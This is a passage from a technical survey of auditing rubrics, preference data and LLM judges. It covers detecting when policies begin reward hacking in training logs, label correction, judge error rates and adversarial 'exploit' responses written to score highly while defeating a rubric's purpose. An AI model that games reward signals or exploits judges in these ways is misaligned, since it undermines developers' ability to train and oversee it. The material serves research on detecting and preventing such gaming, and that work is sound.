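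Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could locate the onset from the training logs. The agent could read the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards, and it could run its own analyses, but it didn't know which bias the researchers had added or how much of the reward came from it. It compared early and late responses, looked for a pattern that had become more common, and narrowed down when the increase began. The table shows the results for the most accurate version:

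| Prompts and added bias | Onset | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, closing phrases | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 |

The large error for the fixed format is less serious than it looks, because that shortcut spread gradually and its estimated onset ranges from step 301 to step 443 across the 12 combinations of thresholds. A simpler monitor that was given three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps missed three of the six cases. Giving it the total rewards didn't help. Comparing responses over time seems to matter because a friendly closing looks harmless until it appears in most responses, which suggests a shortcut. The agent cost about five cents per run.

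However, Wang and colleagues don't report testing the agent on training runs without hacking, not even their own two runs where it never appeared. The agent might raise false alarms in normal training, where a policy's style also changes. Each run also had only one added bias, usually with an obvious sign such as constant use of the word "empower". The agent saw total rewards but not verdicts on single criteria, so the experiment doesn't show whether those verdicts would make detection easier.

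### Describing faults in a model's reasoning

A rubric can also list known mistakes. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Sanders, Weir and colleagues, 2026) builds such lists from reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its final answer) that led to wrong answers. A language model reads a problem, its correct solution and a summary of the failed trace. It then describes the likely errors, gives each a keyword, such as a topic in mathematics, and explains how to recognise it. In each field, about 80% of the available traces produced a list of roughly 250 errors.

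To check a new trace, a judge first selects the relevant keywords and then looks for the errors listed under them. It marks the trace as wrong if it finds even one. The table compares this method with the same judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working without a list. The shares of correct traces accepted follow from the published averages:

| Field | Wrong traces caught, no list | With list | Correct traces accepted, no list | With list |
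|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12% | 63% | 100% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 61% | 92% | 56% |
| Chemical engineering | 78% | 83% | 58% | 60% |

In coding and mathematics, the judge without a list accepted almost every trace. With the list, it caught many more wrong traces but also rejected 44% of the correct ones in mathematics. The benefit also depends on the model. When Qwen3-235B wrote the list and judged the traces, the average of the two accuracy rates rose in mathematics and chemical engineering but fell from 63% to 54% in coding.

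A developer could count the keywords to see which kinds of error become rarer during training, but these counts would be rough. When Sanders and colleagues tested the judge on the failed traces that had supplied the errors, it caught only 44% of them in coding and 43% in mathematics. The model that wrote the descriptions had seen the correct solutions, but the judge had to find the errors without them.

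The lists still worked as a reward. Sanders and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with a small judge, Amazon's Nova Lite. The best accuracy during training was 15.2% with the error list, 10.5% without it, and 16.1% when a program checked every answer. Adding a penalty for very short responses raised the result with the list to about 20%. On the final coding test, which had only 80 problems, the policy trained with the list solved two and the one trained without it solved none.

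The method reportedly needs as little as 20% of the known answers that checking by program requires. With 1,400 training problems, that would be 280 answers. But every version of the model had first trained on 1,600 solved problems. Including those, the method used 1,880 solutions, or 63% of the 3,000 that checking by program would use.

### Prediction, cause and the effect of training

A rubric can support claims about what predicts a score, what caused it, and what a policy will learn from it, but each kind of claim needs different evidence. In the ARGO study, for example, the rubric for general users suggests that their reward model favours responses that accept the user's premise.

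As a prediction, the criterion means that responses accepting the premise tend to score higher. Agreement on held-out pairs is the right kind of evidence for this, but the 76% is for the whole rubric and doesn't show how well this one criterion predicts the score. A good prediction is enough for a developer to choose which responses to inspect.

A causal claim means that accepting the premise itself raises the score. Agreement can't establish this, because responses that accept a premise may also be more complete or more confident. Testing it requires changing only how a response treats the premise and checking whether its score changes, which is the basic idea behind tests of causal faithfulness. CHERRL shows that an explanation can fit the data and still be wrong. In its HealthBench run with self-praise, one version of the detection agent placed the onset within a step of the reference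 but wrongly described the shortcut as a formatting template.

A policy may not learn a behaviour even when that behaviour is known to raise the reward. In CHERRL, every response with the chosen feature received an extra 0.5 points, but no hacking appeared when the feature was a friendly closing on VerInstruct or a fixed format on HealthBench. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the policy sometimes produces, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in the policy's responses for it to discover the bonus in the available time.

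In the other six runs, hacking began between step 68 and step 478. Within each set of prompts, it began earlier when the feature had appeared more often alongside good responses at the start of training. The policy's ability also mattered. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%, and the format spread much more slowly in training after hacking began. A rubric fitted to a reward model contains none of this information because it describes the reward, not the policy.

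Predicting how a criterion will affect training therefore requires a training experiment. A developer could train one group of policies with the full rubric and another without the criterion about accepting premises, then compare how often each group corrects a false premise. Each group should include several runs, since policies trained with the same rubric can also differ. The AMARIS comparisons test whole rubrics this way, with one reported training run for each, but they don't isolate the effect of a single criterion.

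## Finding problems in preference data and shifts in its distribution

The rubrics that ARGO fitted to two reward models reflected both the raters' preferences and the pairs the raters had seen. One way to separate these two influences is to have a judge check every pair against each criterion. The developer then counts how often the criterion applies, how often only one answer meets it, and how often the rater chose that answer in those cases. The last two counts are similar to Auto-Rubric's coverage and precision.

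### How different faults change the counts

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and the criterion is "Corrects a false premise in the question". The table gives invented counts for a sound dataset and for datasets with one fault each:

| Dataset | Pairs where it applies | Pairs it separates | Raters chose the answer that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Too few prompts of this kind | 50 | 20 | 80% |
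| Answers rarely differ | 2,000 | 40 | 80% |
| Noisy labels | 2,000 | 800 | 68% |
| Raters with opposite preferences | 2,000 | 800 | 50% |

When questions with false premises are scarce, the 80% comes from only 16 choices out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from 56% to 94%. The developer needs more of these questions, since extra labels on the existing pairs would not help.

A dataset can contain prompts with false premises but few pairs of answers that handle the premise differently. Usually both answers accept it or both correct it, so raters can't express a preference between accepting and correcting it. Sampling answers from several models might produce more pairs that differ.

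Label noise means that some labels don't reflect what the rater would choose on a careful reading. If raters truly prefer the response that corrects a false premise 80% of the time, and a random 20% of labels are wrong, the recorded share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Random errors move the recorded share towards 50% for every criterion, including ones nobody disputes, such as answering in the user's language. A weak preference about false premises would not affect the shares for those other criteria.

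Opposite preferences among raters can cancel out in the average. If half the raters choose the correction 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, the average is 50%, the same as if no rater had a preference. Only splitting the labels by rater shows the difference, so the dataset must record who gave each label.

A developer can detect a distribution shift by counting how often each rubric criterion applies and separates answers in the training data, then repeating the counts on prompts and responses from actual use. For example, false premises might occur in 20% of the training prompts but in 45% of users' questions. A judge can do the counting without new human labels, but people need to label some of the new pairs to find out whether users still prefer answers that correct the premise.

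*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin) compares whole preference datasets by scale, label noise and information content. Counting the useful pairs for each criterion adds detail, because a large, carefully labelled dataset can still contain only 40 useful pairs for an important criterion.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

These counts require a list of criteria. Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce preference labels. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues start with the labels and look for a short list of principles, a constitution, that lets a language model reconstruct them.

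A model reads each labelled pair and proposes several principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups principles with similar embeddings and keeps one at random from each group. For every pair, a model then picks the answer that better fits each remaining principle, or marks the principle as not relevant. The algorithm compares these votes with the labels and counts the correct, incorrect and irrelevant votes for each principle. It discards principles that are relevant to less than 10% of the data and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

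To look for bias, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models, and PRISM, a dataset of conversations on values and controversial topics with raters from many backgrounds. "Relevant" is the share of pairs to which the principle applied, and "correct" is how often it then matched the label:

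| Choose the answer that… | Arena: relevant | Arena: correct | PRISM: relevant | PRISM: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 97.1% | 57.1% | 96.9% | 57.7% |
| uses a numbered list | 45.5% | 62.3% | 17.7% | 71.6% |
| is too general and vague | 9.6% | 26.8% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| puts neutrality before information | 10.2% | 40.8% | 46.2% | 58.0% |

A weak preference can matter more than a strong one if it applies more often. In 100 Arena pairs, the length principle produces about 14 more correct votes than incorrect ones. The numbered-list principle produces 11 more, although it is correct more often when it applies. The datasets conflict in the last row, where PRISM's raters tended to choose the more neutral answer and Arena's users tended to reject it.

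The method can also describe preferences that differ from a model's own. When Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in general comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of them without a constitution. With a constitution learned from 65 reversed labels, it agreed with 66% of the labels on new pairs. A developer who accidentally swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" columns would probably notice the mistake when reading a constitution learned from the data.

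As with ARGO's rubrics, a constitution that matches people's choices well doesn't show why they made them. Arena's users, for example, may have preferred more complete answers, which tend to be longer. Findeis and colleagues also say that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well.

How the pairs were selected can also influence the principles. The team wanted to know why one group of PRISM raters liked the model Mistral-7B more than other raters did. The constitutions generated from 30 pairs in which this group had preferred Mistral-7B favoured concise answers. But because Mistral-7B won every pair, any tendency of that model would have fitted the labels, whether or not the raters cared about it. There were also too few pairs to test the constitutions on new ones.

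A related toolkit, *Feedback Forensics* (2025), measures which personality traits Chatbot Arena, PRISM and another dataset encourage, and compares models on such traits.

### What the data can measure and what raters preferred

Inverse Constitutional AI asks a model to explain labels, so it may miss reasons the model doesn't propose. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, which first finds how the two answers tend to differ, without looking at the labels, and then checks which differences predict the raters' choices.

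A measurable preference is a difference between the two answers in the dataset's pairs. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the dataset can't measure a preference about formality, no matter how many people label it. An expressed preference is a difference that also predicts which answer won.

WIMHF turns answers A and B into embeddings of 1,536 numbers each and subtracts one from the other. The resulting vector represents how the answers differ, but people can't interpret its numbers directly. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild the vector from 32 learned features, of which an average of four are active for each pair. If a feature represents emoji use, a positive value means A has more emojis, a negative value means B has more, and zero means they don't differ in this way.

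The features have no names at first, so GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values on a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then uses the description to decide which answer in each of 300 other pairs shows the feature more. The researchers keep the feature only if these decisions correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed this test.

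Only the last step uses the labels. For each feature z, a logistic regression estimates

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures how the feature relates to the choice among answers of similar length. Movva and colleagues also convert β into a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret.

Since the earlier steps need no labels, a developer can check whether the answers differ in the intended ways before paying anyone to compare them. For example, raters for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers, sampled from 21 models, differ mainly in style and in whether they engage with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they recommend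 luxury or budget options.

The features predict choices reasonably well, but not as well as a fine-tuned reward model. Their average AUC over five datasets was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for the reward model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The features also matched the reasons people gave to some extent. In a sample of 5,000 written explanations from Community Alignment, 60.4% mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% that mentioned at least one of four random inactive features.

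### Conflicting preferences and votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: Arena, Community Alignment, PRISM, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, the mixture used for the Tulu 3 models, and a collection of Reddit comments. They removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The method is therefore unsuited to finding pairs where a rater chose the answer with a factual error.

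An informal tone makes an answer more likely to win in the Reddit and Arena datasets but less likely to win in PRISM and HH-RLHF. To make the comparison fair, one model judged the same set of features on 10,000 pairs from each dataset. The reversal doesn't prove that the people whose preferences were recorded have different tastes. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments, and someone browsing a forum may enjoy a joke that they would dislike in an answer about abortion. Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets receives contradictory labels about tone, and mixing datasets is common practice.

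Differences within a dataset are easier to attribute to people. Community Alignment identifies its raters, and they disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs instead of a list. The coefficient for paragraphs averaged −0.37, a clear preference for lists, but its standard deviation across raters was 0.42. The model therefore estimates that about 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. A reward model that learns only the average preference would serve those raters badly.

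The strongest preference in Arena was against refusals, with refusing the user's request lowering an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. Among the pairs with the highest values on this feature, the researchers found answers that rightly refused toxic requests but often lost to unsafe answers. Annotators in HH-RLHF had the opposite preference, and going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 14 points.

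Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs where this feature was strongest, with no new human labelling. They trained one reward model on the original data and another on the corrected data. Accuracy on the safety subset of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while performance on the other subsets stayed within the margin of error. The original score was well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the first model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The second was still wrong more than half the time. The experiment doesn't test how a policy trained with these reward models would behave. A developer copying the method should also check harmless requests, because reversing votes against needless refusals would teach the reward model to prefer them.

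In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically centre or left. Reading the pairs helps explain this result. When one user asked what to wear to a formal event, the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. The raters were probably rejecting the topic because it was irrelevant. The dataset seems to have too few prompts where sustainability matters, so a reward model trained on it might penalise the topic even when a user asks about it.

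WIMHF's features are learned descriptions of differences, not a rubric that a judge or rater followed. Each feature is a number computed from embeddings, and its description is another model's summary of that number. When a model made decisions based on the descriptions, their average correlation with the features was only 0.33. If a developer copied the descriptions into a rubric, its verdicts would therefore measure something related to the original features but not identical to them.

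Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, using each method's top 50 features across five datasets. 43 of WIMHF's features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to find broader principles, but it missed the preference for unsafe answers on Arena. Both methods contributed significant features when the researchers combined them, so a developer could reasonably use both.

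### When the judge changes and the data does not

All these counts depend on a model's verdicts, so errors in the verdicts can look like faults in the data. Suppose a judge checks answers for invented citations, and 10% of them really contain one. The judge's sensitivity, the share of real violations it catches, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of clean answers it passes, is 90%. It will report

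0.80 × 0.10 + (1 − 0.90) × 0.90 = 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17

More than half of the reported violations are false alarms, because clean answers are so much more common. If the developer knows both error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the correction gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70 = 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating prevalence.

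Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the correction still works when the true rate differs between the human-labelled sample and the new data, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. That condition may fail when a new model's answers arrive. Suppose the judge's specificity was 98% on the old model's answers, so it reported 9.8% violations. It now reports 17%. The new model may invent citations more often, or it may format real citations in a way that confuses the judge:

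| | Old answers | New answers, if only the judge's accuracy changed | New answers, if only the data changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violations | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Specificity | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Reported violations | 9.8% | 17% | 17% |
| Real violations in 50 reported ones | 41 | 24 | 45 |

The reported rate is the same in both cases, so running the judge on a million more answers would not distinguish them. People could distinguish them by checking 50 of the reported violations, because they would confirm about 24 in one case and 45 in the other. This sample does not measure how many violations the judge missed, so to measure sensitivity, people must also label answers that the judge passed.

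A sample of old data labelled by people can't replace a labelled sample of the new data. Rechecking the judge on the old sample would reveal whether its provider had updated the model. But an unchanged judge would do as well on that sample as before, even if it was making many mistakes on the new data.

The correction is also less precise than counting violations in the human labels directly. If people label 200 random new answers in the example, about 20 have violations and 180 don't. Using these labels to estimate the judge's error rates gives a corrected rate of 10% with a margin of about ±6 points, even if the judge reads unlimited further answers. The direct count gives a margin of about ±4 points. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges reduced the uncertainty on Chatbot Arena comparisons below that of human labels alone. For a judge like this one, the labeled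 sample is more useful for finding out what changed than for correcting the total.

### Applying one model's error rates to another

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a judge's error rates can mislead a developer, because those rates can differ between the models being judged. Fiedler compared the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. On the biology questions, both judges were much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For the judge Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 means the verdicts carry no information and 1 means they are perfect.

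The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with separate samples | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Gemma was better, but the judges' verdicts put it well behind, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake worse. The correction formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so when that number is small, any mismatch in the error rates has a much larger effect on the result. Separate error rates removed most of the bias but gave intervals about 100 points wide, too wide to be useful in practice.

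PPI++ avoids that division. It starts with the share of correct answers in a model's human-labelled sample, then adjusts that share by part of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. If the judge is uninformative, the adjustment shrinks towards zero. PPI++ found the right winner here but overestimated the lead.

Checking whether a judge's error rates differ between models is not always enough. Fiedler found no clear difference in these rates on the mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate. Yet correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. A developer comparing two datasets or two versions of a policy should therefore collect a human sample from each, especially if they expect a small difference.

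### How fine-tuned judges age

A judge's accuracy can also fall because the models it evaluates improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three open models as judges, with three training recipes each, on answers to difficult mathematics problems. In every pair, one answer was correct and the other wrong, and both came from the same model. Four weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, supplied one set of answers. Five stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%, supplied the other. The table shows the range over all judges and recipes:

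| Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on older models' answers: newer answers instead of older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Newer answers: judge retrained on newer answers instead of older ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Older answers: judge retrained on newer answers instead of older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| New questions instead of questions seen in training | −10.2 to +0.6 |

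Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, and in eight of nine cases, judges trained on newer answers did worse on older ones. The first result could mean that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, but the second suggests that judges do best on the kind of answer they trained on. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers, with the one recipe tested, reduced the drop from 5.5 points to 2.9 for one judge, from 1.6 to 0.4 for another, and from 3.2 to 0.8 for the third.

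Unfamiliar questions were often a bigger problem for the judges than answers from newer models. The answers were new to the judges in both conditions, so the difference comes from whether they had seen the questions. A developer who tests a judge on new answers to its training questions will probably overestimate its accuracy on users' prompts.

These judges chose between two whole answers without rubrics, so the drops may differ in size for verdicts on single criteria. The findings matter most for judges trained on a fixed set of answers, such as those in *OpenRubrics* and *R3*. A general-purpose judge with a rubric in its prompt has no such training set. But Fiedler's judges were also general-purpose models, and their accuracy still depended heavily on whose answers they read.

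### Problems that no criterion describes

Even a perfect judge assesses only the criteria in its rubric. For example, annotators at OpenAI favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number. If the rubric requires an answer to be kind and suggest a crisis service, an answer with the US number and one that tells users how to find a local service both pass. The record of these verdicts therefore contains nothing about hotline numbers, and the counts would be the same if the annotators had chosen between the two answers at random.

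The labels can still be evidence that the rubric is missing something. If three raters choose independently and at random between two answers, all three will agree 25% of the time. If they all agree on 70% of the pairs that the rubric scores as ties, they are responding to something the rubric doesn't list. A person can then read those pairs and try to work out what it is.

A similar check compares the criteria with a conventional reward model trained on the same labels. On Arena, WIMHF's features predicted choices almost as well as the reward model, with an AUC of 0.700 against 0.716. On HH-RLHF they reached only 0.587 against 0.789, so the features missed much of what determined the labels. Part of that gap may come from WIMHF ignoring the prompt, since taking the prompt into account improved predictions on this dataset.

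Neither check works for a kind of prompt that is missing from the data. If no question in the data contains a false premise, there are no surprising labels to investigate, and a reward model trained on the same pairs has no more information about false premises than the rubric does. The developer has to find this gap by looking at the questions users ask, either grouping them by topic or reading a sample without relying on the existing criteria.

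## Testing whether the rubric is the real basis of the judgment

Even when a rubric covers everything that matters, a judge may reach its verdicts in some other way. Suppose a judge ignores its rubric and always picks the longer answer. It will make the same choice every time, and any other judge with the same habit will agree with it. It will also agree with people more often than a coin toss would, since favouring the longer answer matched about 57% of users' choices in the Chatbot Arena data that Findeis and colleagues examined. A developer who checked only these three things wouldn't notice that the written criteria had no effect. Finding that out takes a test of faithfulness, listed last in the table:

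| Property | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The judge repeats itself | Run the same judge several times on the same answers | It may make the same mistake each time |
| Judges agree with each other | Give several models the same rubric and answers | They may share a bias |
| Judges agree with people | Compare the verdicts with human labels | They may have different reasons |
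| The criterion drives the verdict | Change the criterion, or only the feature it names, and see whether the verdict changes as it should | Other criteria and other kinds of answer may behave differently |

### Changing one thing at a time

The simplest test of faithfulness is to remove a criterion and run the judge again. One criterion in the blue-sky example limits the answer to three sentences. If a judge that reads the whole rubric still gives the five-sentence answer the same low score after this criterion is removed, the limit may have played no part. But that answer also used an unexplained technical term, which could have kept the score low by itself. The test is more informative with answers that break only the removed criterion.

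A developer learns much less from removing a criterion when the judge decides each criterion in a separate call and a formula adds up the verdicts, because the criterion's points disappear whatever the judge based its verdict on. The developer has to change the criterion's wording or the answer being judged instead.

If a judge bases its verdicts on the rubric, they should stay the same when a criterion is reworded without changing its meaning, and reverse when its meaning is reversed. For example, a judge that answers "yes" for a two-sentence answer when the criterion is "has at most three sentences" should answer "no" when the criterion is "has more than three sentences". If it answers "yes" both times, it may be favoring the answer regardless of the criterion.

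The most direct test changes only the feature that the criterion names. Splitting the short answer's two sentences into four barely changes its content, so the verdict on length should change from yes to no and the other verdicts should stay the same. If the judge now also finds unexplained jargon, its verdicts show a halo effect. The developer also needs a control, such as adding a friendly phrase that no criterion mentions. If the verdict on length changes for 90 of 100 answers after the split and for 5 after the control, the sentence count clearly matters. If the numbers are 30 and 25, most of the changes have another cause, such as random variation between runs.

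Kawabata and Sugawara's comparison of good and bad rubrics changed whole rubrics at once, so it doesn't show which criteria mattered.

### Auditing six sources of rubrics

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compares reusable rubrics from six sources. Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ derive criteria from preference data, and AgentEval derives them from a task description. The sixth is the team's own method, also called PReMISE, in which a model lists 5 to 15 differences between the answers in each pair, then merges criteria that measure the same thing. The team ran every method on four preference datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3 and a set of expert prompts from Chatbot Arena.

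The audit has four axes. Structural adequacy covers the wording of each criterion, such as whether it measures one thing and whether a judge can check it from the prompt and answer. Reliability covers consistency across repeated runs, three judges, and rewording. Preference fit covers how well the rubric matches human choices and which prompts its criteria apply to. Adversarial robustness is resistance to answers written to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose.

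The table shows averages over the four datasets. Agreement between judges is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. "Flips" is the share of pairs on which at least one of five runs differed from the majority. Stability under rewording is a rank correlation, where 1 means the rewording left the ranking unchanged.

| Rubric source | Agreement between judges | Flips | Stability under rewording | Verified exploits | Match with human choices |
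|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 0.558 | 37.8% | 0.544 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 13.9% | 0.365 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 25.9% | 0.585 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 34.6% | 0.592 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 28.1% | 0.702 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, as discovered | 0.531 | 26.3% | 0.597 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, criteria selected by preference | 0.499 | 24.1% | 0.548 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
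| PReMISE, criteria rewritten | 0.519 | 27.4% | 0.609 | 36.0% | 64.9% |

No source led on every measure. Auto-Rubric's verdicts were the most repeatable, but different judges agreed least about them. A flip rate of 26% would result even if each run had only a 6% chance of departing from the judge's usual verdict.

PReMISE's original rubric matched human choices least often because it favoured criteria on which the two answers often differed. Answers often differ in length, for example, but people may prefer the longer one only half the time. Roy and colleagues therefore scored both answers in each training pair and kept only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. This raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judges, two prompt formats and the four datasets.

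However, the judges did just as well with no rubric. Across five of the six combinations of judge and prompt format, agreement with people averaged 65.1% with the original criteria, 68.5% with the selected ones and 68.7% with none. (The sixth is excluded because its judge often failed to return a usable answer without a rubric.) The selection step therefore mostly undid the harm from the original rubric. Since the judges did as well without the selected criteria, their 68.6% agreement with people is no evidence that the criteria produced their choices. The judges may still have used the criteria, which could have corrected some choices and spoiled others.

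### What source specificity measures

*PReMISE* also reports whether a rubric fits the dataset it came from better than another dataset. For each prompt, a model decides which criteria apply, and the average share is the rubric's applicability. Source specificity is the difference between two such averages:

source specificity = applicability on the source dataset − applicability on another dataset

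PReMISE discovered a rubric in UltraFeedback. On a typical UltraFeedback prompt, 57.7% of its criteria applied, compared with 50.2% on a typical HH-RLHF prompt, so its specificity to UltraFeedback was 7.5 points. For AgentEval's four criteria, the figures were 82.4% and 88.3%, a specificity of −5.9 points. Criteria that apply this widely are little help in identifying what distinguishes one dataset from another.

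A high value isn't always desirable. When the team selected criteria by preference on the expert prompts, 58.1% applied to those prompts and 28.2% to UltraFeedback. That rubric describes its source well but would give a judge much less guidance after a distribution shift. The measure also depends only on prompts, so a rubric can be highly specific even if the judge never uses it.

Applicability also helps to explain Auto-Rubric's odd results, because a judge can easily give the same answer every time about criteria that almost never apply. Only 3% of Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to a typical UltraFeedback prompt, although the headings published by Xie and colleagues separated 72% to 98% of their test pairs. The method evidently produced a much narrower rubric when Roy and colleagues ran it.

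### Why agreement does not prevent exploitation

To measure exploitation, Roy and colleagues had one model write 500 responses per criterion, each meant to score highly while defeating the criterion's purpose. A second model scored them from 0 to 10, and a third, which didn't see the scores, judged whether each high-scoring response was a real exploit. The exploit rate is the share of all responses that scored at least 7 and were judged to be real exploits.

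One of the criteria requires a response to derive its claims from evidence. An attacker can fill a response with citations and technical terms but leave its claims unsupported. If three judges all treat citations as evidence, they may score the response 8, 8 and 9, agreeing closely on a wrong verdict. Agreement tests normally don't reveal this problem because they use ordinary answers, in which citations and real support tend to occur together.

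In the audit, how well judges agreed on criteria was only loosely related to how well the criteria resisted attack. Judges agreed about equally well on the criteria from Inverse Constitutional AI and AgentEval, but attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time against Inverse Constitutional AI's criteria and 33.0% of the time against AgentEval's. A low exploit rate also doesn't make a rubric good. Roy and colleagues suggest that vague or rarely applicable criteria are harder to attack because they give the attacker no precise target.

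The team then rewrote PReMISE's criteria using a fixed set of edits, such as adding conditions for when a criterion applies, naming superficial features that earn no credit, or capping the score. They accepted an edit only if, on separate data, it reduced exploits without lowering agreement between judges. In the final audit, the exploit rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement fell from 0.531 to 0.519. When edits were allowed to lower agreement, the exploit rate fell to 29.9% and agreement to 0.488.

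The rewritten rubric still matched human choices only 64.9% of the time, and the rubric with 68.6% accuracy had an exploit rate of 43.2%, so the two headline improvements come from different rubrics. The exploit rates are also rough. When three people checked 42 responses, they judged that 6 of the 22 the verifier had flagged were not exploits, and the verifier had missed 3 of the 19 exploits they identified.

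### Dividing a failure among the criteria

Removing one criterion at a time can make every criterion look unimportant. The long answer about the sky breaks both the sentence limit and the rule on jargon. If an answer must satisfy every criterion to pass, this one still fails when either rule is removed, because it breaks the other.

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, address this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the criteria and the result is the failed answer. Imagine adding the criteria to an empty rubric in random order. The answer passes until the rubric includes a criterion that the judge marked "no", and that criterion receives the full credit for the failure. Averaging over all orders gives

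share of criterion j = 1/|F| if j is in F, and 0 otherwise

F is the set of criteria the judge marked "no", and |F| is how many there are. For the long answer, the sentence limit comes before the jargon rule in half of the orders, so each gets ½. The criterion about blue light gets 0 because the answer satisfied it. A weighted sum doesn't need this calculation because it already shows each criterion's contribution.

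If people have labelled some answers as good or bad, a developer can add up these shares. Failing a bad answer counts for a criterion, and failing a good one counts against it. A criterion has a unique catch when it is the only one that fails a bad answer, so deleting it would let that answer pass.

Asgari and colleagues tested this on 108 reports about security problems in 12 simulated cloud systems. They had planted every flaw, so they knew which reports were correct. A rubric generated by Claude Opus 5.5 failed 34 of the 36 correct reports, mostly because it required content the task hadn't asked for, such as advice on fixing the problems. The model then revised the rubric using 36 labelled reports. The revised rubric passed more than 80% of correct reports and still caught as many flawed ones as before.

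Rubrics got worse when models reviewed them without labels. After four rounds of review by Opus, a handwritten rubric that had passed 97.2% of correct reports passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Across all 12 series of revisions, models deleted 186 criteria, of which 78 had a unique catch and only 2 carried any blame, so the reviewers removed useful criteria and kept harmful ones. A developer can prevent much of this by rejecting any edit that deletes a unique catch or adds a criterion with blame, and by locking criteria that came from people or labels. Criteria against rare faults need the lock because they may earn no credit in a small labelled sample.

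A related experiment gives direct evidence that a rubric's content influences verdicts. Given the same 72 reports, the same judge passed about 96% of correct reports with handwritten criteria and about 4% with generated ones. Switching between three judges changed these figures by only a few percentage points, although all three were Claude models and may judge in similar ways.

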